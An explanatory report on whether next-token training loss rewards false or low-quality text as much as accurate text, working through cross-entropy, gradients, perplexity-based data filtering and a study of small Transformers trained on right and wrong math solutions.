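# Does next-token training reward false or low-quality text as much as accurate text?

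## What does a next-token objective reward?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude acquire most of their knowledge by predicting text from websites, books, code and other sources, one piece at a time. A training algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the piece that actually followed becomes a little more probable. Nothing in this process checks whether the text is accurate or well written. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that statements in the training data carry no "true/false" labels. A page that gives the wrong year for a treaty goes through the same procedure as a page that gives the right one, and so does a page of advertising slogans.

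Whether a model gains as much from false or low-quality text as from accurate text affects what developers should train it on and how far users should trust what it has learned.

### Tokens and the stages of training

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each model works with a fixed list of them. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for researchers who collect ratings of words, gives the examples of "picture", which is a single token, and "picnic", which splits into "pic" and "nic". The list for Meta's Llama 3 models has 128 thousand entries.

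Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model predicts a huge corpus token by token. One recent model, *Motif 3* (2026), was pretrained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue any text but has not been further trained to answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Unlike pretraining, it often involves a person or an automated system judging the model's answers and rewarding good ones.

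Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a corpus of that size "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". Base models may copy these, and post-training removes some of what they copy, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Base models also make errors they did not copy, even when the training text is free of mistakes.

### The loss

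Pretraining lowers a single number, the next-token loss, also called cross-entropy loss. For a text of N tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to the token in position i after seeing all the tokens before it. If the model gave that token a probability of 1, the token adds nothing to the sum. A probability of one half adds 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Researchers often report the exponential of the average loss instead, under the name perplexity. Low perplexity means that the model finds the text predictable.

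*Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) lists a model's losses on a phrase from Gabriel García Márquez's novel *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, "inspired by the prints in one of Melquíades' books". The loss on "inspired" is 8.75 nats, which means the model gave it a probability of about one in 6,300. The loss on "by" is 0.20 nats. The name Melquíades splits into four tokens. The loss is 3.76 nats on "Mel" and almost zero on the other three, because the rest of the name is easy to predict after "Mel". The average loss over the thirteen tokens is about 2.1 nats, a perplexity of about 8, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

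Melquíades and his books are fictional, but the next-token loss is calculated the same way for a sentence about them as for a sentence from a medical textbook. It depends only on the tokens in the text and the probabilities the model gave them.

### Why the minimum lies at the training distribution

The formula above concerns one text. To see where training leads, take the average over everything the corpus might contain. Write P for the probability distribution of the training text and Q for the distribution that the model assigns. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

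$$\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\log\frac{1}{Q}\right] = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\log\frac{1}{P}\right] + \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\log\frac{P}{Q}\right] = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

*Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) sets out the derivation in this form. It takes one line of algebra, multiplying and dividing by P inside the logarithm. H(P) is the entropy of the text, meaning how unpredictable the text is even to a reader who knows its distribution perfectly. No model's loss can be lower than H(P), so researchers also call it the irreducible loss. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from that of the data. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

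Training changes Q and leaves P alone, so it can reduce only the divergence, which is smallest when the model reproduces the distribution of the training text. P describes what people wrote, and no term in the equation measures whether it is true. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later article by the same authors (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes a diagram that summarises next-word prediction as a step that optimises "plausibility, not correctness".

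A small example shows what this means for a fact. Suppose a question occurs many times in the corpus, always in the same words, and that 90% of the texts answer it correctly and 10% give one particular wrong answer. Let each answer be a single token. A model that gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the training data, here called a frequency-matching model, puts 90% on the correct answer. Its expected loss is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.325 nats. Other models do worse:

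| Probability the model gives to the correct answer | Loss on a correct text (nats) | Loss on a wrong text (nats) | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 80% | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.362 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.470 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 6.908 | 0.692 |

A model that assigns 99% probability to the correct answer is more accurate than its data, and its loss is 0.145 nats higher than that of a model that matches the data. At 99.9%, the loss is practically the same as for a model that assigns 50% to each of the two answers. A model that was certain of the correct answer would have infinite loss, because it would eventually encounter text to which it had assigned zero probability.

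If the shares are reversed, so that nine texts in ten are wrong, the frequency-matching model assigns 90% to the false answer, again with an expected loss of 0.325 nats. A model that assigned 90% to the true answer would now have an expected loss of 2.08 nats. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) introduced *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and used the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because the answer is likely in its training text. The frequency-matching model is well calibrated in both cases because its probabilities match how often each answer appears in the text, but they don't measure how likely each answer is to be true.

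In this example, the model gives the false answer only when its answers are drawn at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots commonly do. Because the truth has a 90% majority, always taking the most probable token gives the correct answer every time. The example also assumes that nothing earlier in the text hints at which answer is coming. If the wrong answers all appeared on one kind of website and the model could recognise it, matching the data would mean giving the wrong answer in text from that kind of site and the right one elsewhere.

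A real model also differs from its data more than the example suggests. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) uses counts of how often each possible token follows a given string of tokens in a corpus. Most long strings occur once or never, so counts are not useful for them, and a model has to generalize from similar strings. The loss formula sets the target but does not determine how a model of limited size will generalize to those strings.

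### Every token has the same weight

The loss formula averages over all tokens, counting each one once. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, lists this as a limitation of its method because the objective "weights every token equally" and does not distinguish between tokens that are more and less important to predict. Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, still describe equal weighting as the usual practice.

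Suppose a page about a medicine has one token for the dose and a 40-token copyright notice at the foot. If training raises the probability of the printed dose from 50% to 99%, the total loss on the page falls by 0.68 nats. Reducing the loss on each token of the copyright notice by 0.017 nats lowers the total by the same amount, although only the dose matters to a patient.

Tokens with equal weight in the loss can still have unequal influence on the model. Boilerplate is easy to predict, and once a model gives a token 99% probability, little loss remains and training on that token barely changes the model. Li and colleagues argue that equal weighting lets frequent, uninformative tokens dominate learning. That is plausible early in training and for tokens that stay hard to predict, but less plausible for a boilerplate notice the model has seen many times.

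Equal token weights are a good default because, as Helm and colleagues note, with unlimited data they make the true distribution of the text the optimum, and any other weights pull the model away from it. With finite data, developers routinely depart from equal weights, mostly without changing the formula. Leaving a document out of the corpus amounts to giving its tokens a weight of zero, and including it twice amounts to a weight of two. Developers therefore make judgements of value in pretraining mainly through their choice of data.

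Developers can also weight tokens within the loss formula itself. Li and colleagues multiplied each token's loss by TF-IDF, a score borrowed from document search that is high for words that are frequent in one passage and rare in others. In a paragraph on Einstein, "relativity" counts for more than "the" or formatting symbols. They gave five existing models further training with this loss, updating only a small set of added parameters in each. The verbatim strings that the models reproduced from the training data became 14% shorter on average, with no loss of general predictive ability. But because the score is based on word counts, this kind of weighting can favour content over padding without favouring accurate text. A wrong dose would get the same extra weight as the right one, since it is just as rare and distinctive.

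### False, low-quality, empty

Different kinds of bad text have different effects in training. This report follows Lin and colleagues' strict standard for false text, under which a claim is true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world. A claim that holds only within a belief system, such as "Libras have friendly personalities", counts as false. Some false statements are random errors, such as a typo in a date, which nobody could predict from the question. Others are coherent falsehoods, which follow one consistent rule or story, as the claims of a conspiracy theory do, so a model can learn to predict the next one.

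Low-quality text serves its reader badly because it is clumsy, disorganized, repetitive or lacking in substance. The kinds with the least substance are filler and junk text. Filler is fluent but says little, such as cookie notices and padded introductions to recipes. Junk text has little or no usable content, such as random strings, shuffled words or spam.

Accuracy and writing quality vary separately. A nurse's hurried note may record the dose correctly despite three misspellings and no punctuation, while an article on a battle that never took place may have elegant prose, section headings and a bibliography. Selecting text for polish would keep the false article and discard the accurate note.

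### Three senses of "reward"

Pretraining assigns no rewards, so "reward" is a figure of speech here. It can mean at least three things: the loss on a text, the update from training on that text, or the pressure a whole corpus puts on a model to represent what is true.

A text's loss depends on the model predicting it. In the 90/10 example, the frequency-matching model gives a correct text a loss of 0.105 nats at the answer and a wrong text 2.303 nats, because correct texts are in the majority. A careful report of a surprising discovery may get a higher loss than a myth that thousands of pages repeat word for word.

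The order reverses for the update, where a text with a very high loss can change the model most, whether or not it is accurate. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the training step as if it were reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. The token in the data gets a reward equal to one divided by the probability the model gave it, so less likely tokens get larger rewards. Every other token gets zero. If the text contains the wrong answer, the right answer gets no reward, and its probability falls because all the probabilities must add up to one. In the 90/10 example, a single wrong text shifts the balance between the two answers nine times as strongly as a single correct one. But there are nine times as many correct texts, so the effects cancel and the model settles at 90%.

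The pressure over a whole corpus is harder to calculate, because the answer to one question can also affect how well a model predicts other text. The boiling point of water at sea level, for example, bears on recipes, laboratory notes and the arithmetic in engineering manuals. If a model that internally represents the correct figure predicts those texts better than one that does not, lowering the total loss favours that representation. The same model may still give the wrong figure a 10% probability where 10% of the corpus's answers are wrong, because representing the true answer is a separate task from predicting which answer a page will print. The 90/10 calculation considers only one question, so it cannot show how strongly real text favours representing the correct answer.

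## Does accurate text get a lower loss than false or empty text?

The loss on a finished text is the easiest of the three senses of "reward" to check, because anyone with access to a model's probabilities can calculate it. A true statement of a well-known fact usually gets a lower loss than a false one. But the gap is small when averaged over a whole passage, and for many facts it disappears or reverses. Style often affects the loss more than accuracy does.

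### One false name in 200 tokens

A trained model's loss might average 2.5 nats a token on a 200-token passage about the discovery of penicillin, or 500 nats in total. The passage names the discoverer once. If each name is a single token, and the model gives the true name, "Fleming", a probability of 0.6 and the false name, "Pasteur", a probability of 0.01, the loss at that position is −ln 0.6, or 0.5 nats, for "Fleming" and −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats, for "Pasteur". Using the false name therefore adds 4.1 nats to the passage's total loss, or 0.02 nats a token, and raises perplexity from 12.2 to 12.4.

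This estimate leaves out how the false name affects the loss on the rest of the passage. A second "Pasteur" would add little loss, since the model can copy the name from earlier in the text. "St Mary's Hospital, London", where Fleming worked, would become harder to predict. But even if such effects made the falsehood add five times as much loss, the increase would be only 0.1 nats a token.

For other facts, the true and false versions may have the same loss. A passage about a little-known shipwreck might name the second mate. If the model has not learned his name, it may give the true name and a false one the same low probability, say 0.005, which makes the losses equal. When a misconception is popular, the false version has the lower loss. Many people believe that Charles Lindbergh was the first to fly the Atlantic non-stop, although John Alcock and Arthur Brown did it eight years earlier.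 If the model gives "Lindbergh" a probability of 0.6 and "Alcock" 0.1, the loss on the correct passage is 1.8 nats higher.

Filler has a lower loss than any of these passages. At 1 nat per token, 200 tokens of filler have a total loss of 200 nats. The table compares the cases, assuming the other 199 tokens have the same total loss in every passage except the filler.

| 200-token passage | Probability of the name | Total loss (nats) | Loss per token (nats) |
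|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact, true name | 0.6 | 500.0 | 2.500 |
| Well-known fact, false name | 0.01 | 504.1 | 2.520 |
| Obscure fact, true name | 0.005 | 504.8 | 2.524 |
| Obscure fact, false name | 0.005 | 504.8 | 2.524 |
| Misconception, true name | 0.1 | 501.8 | 2.509 |
| Misconception, false name | 0.6 | 500.0 | 2.500 |
| Filler | n/a | 200.0 | 1.000 |

The accurate account of the shipwreck has a higher loss than the false account of penicillin. From the right-hand column alone, a reader could pick out the filler but not the false passages.

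### Measured differences in style and authorship

The probabilities above are invented, but measurements on real text suggest that 0.02 nats is small next to ordinary differences in wording. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) used GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, to measure the perplexity of personal narratives before and after three AI systems rewrote them. The originals averaged 22.8. The average fell to 17.7 after rewriting by GPT-5.4, to 20.7 after Claude Sonnet and to 21.8 after Gemini 3.1 Pro. These drops equal about 0.25, 0.10 and 0.04 nats per token, so even the smallest is about twice the 0.02 nats that the false name adds.

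The gap between human-written text and text that a model wrote from scratch is wider still. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compared human answers to questions with answers of similar length by ChatGPT and by Mistral-7B, a small open model. It measured perplexity with five models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families. The median perplexity of the AI answers was 0.24 to 0.45 times that of the human answers, which is a difference of 0.8 to 1.4 nats of loss per token. With the largest GPT-2 model, the median was 6.38 for ChatGPT's answers and 26.42 for the human ones. A random AI answer had lower perplexity than a random human answer about nine times in ten. This advantage comes from the wording, so a chatbot's wrong answers probably have most of it too.

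Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, compared the perplexity of real and fake news stories written by humans and by AI. They started with about 4,600 fake stories and a larger set of real ones, all assessed by the fact-checking site GossipCop, and had the language models GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 produce new versions. Among the human-written stories, the real ones had lower perplexity than the fake ones. Among the AI-written stories, the fake ones had lower perplexity, and the more freedom the AI had in writing a fake story, the lower its perplexity was.

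The study is limited as evidence about next-token loss because its perplexities apparently came from BERT, which learned to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one. The comparison was also uneven, since the AI only paraphrased the real stories but rewrote some of the fake ones to be more convincing and composed others from a title and some related sentences. Still, the human-written stories are the best evidence here that false text can have a higher loss on average, though that difference did not hold when the AI wrote the stories.

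The loss on misinformation also varies with its style. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) includes misleading evidence in six styles, among them an encyclopedia entry, a news report and a blog post. The formal, objective styles had lower perplexity than the narrative, subjective ones, so a false claim can get a lower loss just because it is written like a reference work.

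Researchers use low perplexity to find believable false statements. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) tests whether a model's internal activity distinguishes true statements from false ones. It starts with true sentences and swaps in wrong values from elsewhere in the dataset. The model under test then scores every candidate, and sampling favours the false sentences with the lowest perplexity. The method works because a wrong value can fit a sentence well enough for the model to assign it a high probability.

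A similar mismatch appears when models write the text themselves. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model GPT-J on Wikipedia articles, using either ordinary training or differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single example. The models then wrote articles on given titles, and an automatic checker compared each claim with the real Wikipedia page. On science topics, the privately trained model often had the lower perplexity. But the checker found support for 53.6% of its claims, against 56.1% for the ordinary model. The gap is modest, and the checker agreed only partly with human judges, though the judges also found more unsupported claims in the privately trained model's articles.

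### Comparing like with like

The false name is hard to detect in the average loss because the average includes 199 other tokens. In a ten-token sentence, the same name would add 0.41 nats per token. To measure factual knowledge with loss, researchers therefore compare texts that differ only in the fact. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) introduced FACTOR, a test that creates false variations of a true statement from a corpus and checks whether the model gives the true statement a higher likelihood than the variations. FACTOR ranked models differently from perplexity, and its ranking agreed better with how accurately the models wrote.

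Another way is to keep the whole statement and change what comes before it. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) pairs openings such as "The following statement is factually true:" and "The following statement is factually false:", and scores a statement from its likelihood after each. The statement is worded the same both times, so the effect of rare or clumsy wording largely cancels out. The loss on an isolated text includes no such comparison, and neither does pretraining, since a false page in the corpus seldom comes with a corrected version.

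Both methods suggest that a model's probabilities can carry information about truth, even though the average loss on a passage mostly reflects other things. Which of two contradictory answers a model comes to prefer depends on what its training texts had in common.

### Why a low loss means a weak update

A low loss mainly means that the model has little left to learn from the text. Filler has the lowest loss in the table, but that doesn't show that training favours it most.

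To produce probabilities, a model first computes a score for every token on its list. It then takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum, so that the results add up to one. If z is the score and p the resulting probability, the loss on one observed token is

$$L = -z_{\text{observed}} + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each score changes, is

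$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where y is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all the others. In words, the gradient on the scores is the predicted distribution minus the observed token. Training moves the scores in the opposite direction, raising the observed token and lowering the rest.

If the model gave the observed token a probability of 0.99, the gradient on that token's score is −0.01. For the true name in the penicillin passage it is −0.4, and for the false name −0.99. The false name's gradient is therefore about two and a half times as large as the true name's, although its loss is nine times as high. The size of the gradient can never exceed 1, however surprising the token. The same formula gives the nine-to-one ratio in the 90/10 example, where the gradient has a size of 0.9 for a wrong text and 0.1 for a correct one.

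Training passes this difference back through the network, so the change in the model's internal numbers also depends on other things. But when the difference is close to zero, as in a familiar copyright notice, training has almost nothing to pass back.

Filler at 1 nat a token still has some effect on training. If every token had the same probability, that probability would be 0.37 and the push would be 0.63, compared with a push of 0.92 for a passage at 2.5 nats a token. Real filler is less even, because the model predicts long stretches almost perfectly and a few tokens poorly.

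A strong push does not guarantee learning either. Suppose a text records fair coin tosses and the model already gives each side a probability of one half. Every toss pushes the scores with a strength of 0.5, but heads and tails push in opposite directions and cancel out over time. The loss stays at 0.69 nats a toss and the model learns nothing further. Loss is therefore a poor measure of what remains to be learned, because it includes the irreducible part.

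*Mixture-of-Skills* (2024) reports this problem in estimating difficulty for its method of balancing training data. Three models of different sizes gave mathematics text lower perplexity than most of the other data, even though mathematics was harder to learn by the paper's own measure. The symbols and fixed layouts of mathematical writing are easy to predict, which lowers the average even if the model has trouble with the few tokens that require a calculation.

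In extreme cases, an outright error can add almost nothing to the loss. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved this for the task of copying a string of 0s and 1s. Their result covers a broad class of Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. If such a model copies some endlessly extendable string with complete confidence, then there are other strings that it copies wrongly, and its average loss on them approaches zero as they get longer. One example is a string of 0s that ends in a single 1. As the string gets longer, the last digit affects the model's output less, and the loss on that digit is averaged with the loss on more correct digits.

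They also proved that the gradient on the wrongly copied string vanishes, so training on it hardly corrects the mistake. Experiments with a small Transformer and Google's Gemma 3 4B followed the predicted trend, though Gemma's results were noisy. The same averaging applies to a wrong name in a long article, although copying long strings of digits is far from ordinary reading.

### Perplexity as a quality score

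Developers have nevertheless used perplexity to choose training text, since it is simple to compute and needs no human judgement. They usually test the selection by training a model on it and measuring how well the model performs. This shows whether the text was useful for training, but not whether it was true.

Early filters removed pages with high perplexity, on the theory that text unlike Wikipedia was unnatural and harmful. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared this approach with alternatives. They ranked pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, by perplexity under a separate reference model. Then they trained new models on the lowest, middle or highest part of the ranking, keeping 10, 30, 50 or 70% of the data.

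The middle band did best. Training on the middle 50% gave 0.97% lower perplexity on held-out web text than training on everything, and training on the middle 30% gave 0.80% lower perplexity. The lowest band did worst, and did even worse when it was selected using a larger reference model. This fits the gradient argument, because a model can learn little from pages that a good model already predicts very well. The gains were small, since 0.97% lower perplexity is only about 0.01 nats per token. The pages had also already passed filters for repetition and stray symbols.

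Marion and colleagues also ranked pages by the average length of the vector "predicted distribution minus observed token", which is the gradient on the scores from the previous section. Here too the middle band gave the best model, ahead of the band with the largest gradients, and the lowest band gave the worst. None of these models beat one trained on all the data.

Perplexity can be more useful for weighting text-quality rules than for choosing pages directly. In *Text Quality-Based Pruning for Efficient Training of Language Models*, Sharma, Padthe and colleagues (2024) combined 14 simple rules about features such as sentence structure, repeated words and length. They weighted each rule by how much lower perplexity was on text that satisfied it. Small models trained without the lowest-scoring 40% of a web corpus gained an average of 0.9 percentage points across 14 tasks. The rules describe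 well-formed sentences, which a fabricated biography can contain as easily as a real one.

A filter that keeps only predictable text can also throw away knowledge. In *POINTS*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a model that handles both images and text. They ranked image captions by perplexity and kept the lowest 20%, about one million items. The resulting model outperformed one trained on a dataset five times as large. But when they looked at the top and bottom of the ranking, they found no difference in quality. The 20% with the highest perplexity often contained obscure knowledge, such as version numbers of games and serial numbers of computers.

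Liu and colleagues considered such facts too rare to help the model much, and their results support that for general image tasks. But the same filter would remove the text a model needs to learn obscure facts. The shipwreck passage likewise has a high loss because the model does not know the fact, whether or not the passage gets it right.

Loss is more informative when compared across many models. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, collected the losses of 90 public models on text from 9,841 web domains. For each domain, they checked whether models with lower loss also scored higher on a benchmark, a standard test of ability. They then trained new models on text from the domains where this relationship was strongest. A domain with a high average loss could be selected if better models had a lower loss on it than worse ones.

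In the first experiments, with models of 160 million parameters, the method beat random selection and came close to the best hand-designed filter. Later tests, with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, showed larger gains on a raw pool of web text but no benefit on a pool that was already heavily filtered. Thrush and colleagues could have foreseen the lack of benefit, since nearly all the domains in the filtered pool had similar correlations with the benchmarks.

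*Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) replaces perplexity with word counts to make filtering faster. The filter looks up how common each token is in the corpus, calculates the mean and spread of these values for each document, and discards the documents farthest from the typical values. This took a quarter of an hour on six billion tokens, compared with 216 hours of processor time for perplexity. Models trained on the filtered text had the best average over 20 benchmarks.

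When the word-frequency mean and perplexity were each used to remove the most extreme 10% of documents, about half of the removed documents were the same. The word-frequency filter caught pages of line breaks, foreign characters or nouns in no order, while the documents with the most extreme perplexity looked like normal sentences but were meaningless. Seo and colleagues also cite earlier findings that perplexity filters can let repetitive noise through as valid text.

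Whether their filter accepts a page depends heavily on what else is in the corpus. When they added a Chinese dataset 1% as large as the English one, the filter marked nearly all the Chinese pages as noise, and it accepted such pages only once there were more of them. A well-written article can therefore fail because the corpus contains few pages like it. Replacing "Fleming" with "Pasteur" would change the filter's result only if one name were more common than the other, regardless of which was correct.

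Researchers still use perplexity to select data for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, and often remove the examples with the lowest and highest scores. *SynthCoder* (2025), a paper on code completion, drops the 5% of examples with the lowest perplexity because the model has probably mastered them, and the 5% with the highest because they contain more errors. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) includes, as a standard method for comparison, keeping only examples between the 30th and 60th percentiles of perplexity. *PPL-Factory* (2026) adjusts the selection to the task and the amount of data, and reports better results on reasoning tasks than training on the full dataset.

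Other recent studies found perplexity less useful for selecting training data. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared perplexity with a score for how much each code pretraining sample affects performance on particular tasks. On some tasks, samples in the middle of the perplexity range were the least useful, the opposite of what Marion and colleagues found for web text. The differences were all slight, and the study concluded that perplexity could not be used to identify the valuable samples. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) chooses fine-tuning examples that cover a wide range of material. Using perplexity instead of random sampling within that method brought no noticeable gain, and it made some results worse when the amount of data was small.

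## When training texts contradict each other, does the model favour the correct one?

If half the texts in a corpus answer a question correctly and the other half all give the same wrong answer, a model that matches those frequencies splits its probability evenly between the two. A real model might still favour the correct answer, because it has to generalize from limited data and correct answers often follow a rule that covers many cases. Someone who understands multiplication can work out thousands of products, but would have to memorize careless mistakes one at a time.

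Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this idea by training small Transformers from scratch on mathematics problems with both right and wrong solutions. The first version, from March 2026, made stronger claims than later checks supported. Krestnikov has withdrawn those claims, but they may still appear in summaries of that version. The results below come from the November 2026 version.

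### Equal numbers of right and wrong solutions

The main corpus has 5,000 problems of several kinds, including factoring, solving equations and differentiation. Each problem appears with one correct solution and one wrong one, so correct solutions are no more common than wrong ones.

One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and arrives at 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contain random errors, such as a last step that gives 2x + 11. In another, they apply a coherent false rule to every problem of the same type. For brackets, the rule is that a(b + c) equals ab + c, so this problem becomes 6x + 5 − 4x and the answer is 2x + 5.

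The models follow the general design of GPT-2 and have between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion. Each character is a token. For the main results, Krestnikov trained four models of each size on each version of the corpus, starting from different random numbers.

### Why the usual comparison favours the truth

An obvious test is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem. Pair accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the correct solution has the higher probability. Random errors bias this test, although its 50% chance baseline makes it look fair.

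Suppose half the training texts give the right answer and the other half are split evenly among N wrong answers. A model that matches these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.5/N, or 0.05 if N is 10. The right answer is then ten times as likely as any one wrong answer, even though the model has only copied the proportions in its data and the wrong answers together are as likely as the right one.

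Krestnikov corrected for this by listing every wrong answer that the error-making program could produce and adding up their probabilities. The correct share is then

$$\text{correct share} = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{correct}) + \sum_{j=1}^{N} p(\text{error}_j)}$$

A model that matches the frequencies in its training data has a correct share of exactly 50%, however many different errors are possible. A higher share means the model gives the truth more weight than it has in the data.

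| Possible wrong answers (N) | Probability of the right answer | Probability of each wrong answer | Pair accuracy | Share against one wrong answer | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% (tie) | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 100% | 91% | 50% |

Pair accuracy validly measures which answer a model ranks higher, which is enough for a test of factual knowledge such as FACTOR. But it cannot show that training favours truth over falsehood, because the result depends on how many forms the falsehood takes.

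### Results for random and coherent errors

With random errors, the 86-million-parameter models had an average correct share of 59.0%. Comparing the right solution with only the one wrong solution that appeared in the corpus gives 77.6%, and pair accuracy was 87.4%. Measured from the 50% baseline, the two higher figures make the preference look three to four times as large as it is.

The loss penalises a nine-point preference only slightly. When the data are split evenly, a model that splits its probability 59 to 41 has an expected loss 0.016 nats per problem above the minimum.

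Krestnikov also used a second corpus, in which a problem comes with either a right or a wrong solution rather than both. The largest models agree closely on the two corpora, but the smaller ones do not:

| Parameters | Random errors, main corpus | Random errors, second corpus | Coherent errors, second corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
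| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

The smallest models could score 18.6% without favouring wrong answers, because a model that has not learned the mathematics spreads its probability over many strings, and most of the strings on the list are wrong. To gauge this effect, Krestnikov trained models on a related set of problems with no wrong solutions, where the correct share should be 100%. The 86-million-parameter models scored 99.7%, but the smallest scored 64.1%. The measure could therefore miss a small preference in small models. The main corpus provides evidence of a preference only at the largest size.

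The 59% figure may overstate how much the model favours correct answers, because the correct share compares the correct answer only with wrong answers that the program could have produced. A model that learned to write "some wrong number" might put some of that probability on other wrong numbers, which would raise the share without any preference for truth. The check on models trained without wrong solutions cannot rule this out, because those models never learned to write errors.

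With coherent errors, the correct share on the main corpus was between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. It was probably below half because the false solutions were on average about half a character shorter, not because the models favoured the false rule. A solution's probability is the product of its characters' probabilities, so each extra character lowers it. Among solutions of equal length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3% on the main corpus and 49.3% to 49.9% on the second, so the false rule got about as much probability as the correct one at every size.

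False rules can have this effect even when they contradict each other mathematically. In one variant, the false answers were always one too high for addition and two too low for subtraction, so a model could still predict each wrong answer from the problem. The smallest models had a pair accuracy of 49.0%, against a baseline of 50%, which is fair here because each problem has only one possible wrong answer.

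The difference between random and coherent errors also appears in what the models write. Krestnikov had them solve 500 problems by always choosing the most probable next character. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8%, and models trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%. The gap was similar at every size, including sizes where the correct share on the main corpus showed no preference. When errors are scattered, the right answer can be the most probable one even with less than half the total probability, so a user who sees only the model's first choice can still get the right answer.

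In mathematics, unusually, a short rule determines every right answer. To test ordinary text, Krestnikov replaced names, places and dates in Wikipedia paragraphs. When the replacements followed one fixed scheme, the models preferred the original paragraph in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they did not filter out the consistent falsehoods. When the replacements were random, they preferred the original in about 70% of pairs. That figure cannot be interpreted, because a typical paragraph had eight replacements with thousands of possible values each, and a model that matched the frequencies in its training text would prefer the original in nearly every pair. It is therefore still unknown whether models favour the truth over scattered errors in ordinary prose.

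### When the model can predict the error

Coherent and random errors differ in several ways, so Krestnikov ran another test that mainly changed one of them, whether the wrong answer could be predicted from the problem. Every wrong answer was a product from the problem plus an offset. In the random version, nothing in the problem indicated which wrong answer would appear. In the learnable version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten offsets in a table was added, so a model that learned the table could predict the wrong answer.

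For both versions, Krestnikov calculated the correct share against the same kind of list, with about 17 possible wrong answers per problem. The models were larger, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and used the more modern design of Alibaba's Qwen3. Krestnikov tested them on problems outside their training data.

| What determines the wrong answer | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
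|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the problem (random) | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One coherent rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| One digit, through a table (learnable) | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| No wrong answers in training | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

The pattern barely changed when the models were made seven times larger, so size alone did not strengthen the preference for the truth in this range. When two or three digits together selected the offset, the models had more trouble learning the connection, and the share at 474 million parameters rose to about 49%. In another version, the wrong answer followed an exact rule based on the sum of all the numbers in the problem. None of the models learned that rule, and the share was 54.8%, the same as for random errors. Errors that follow a rule can therefore have the same effect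 as random ones if the model cannot learn the rule.

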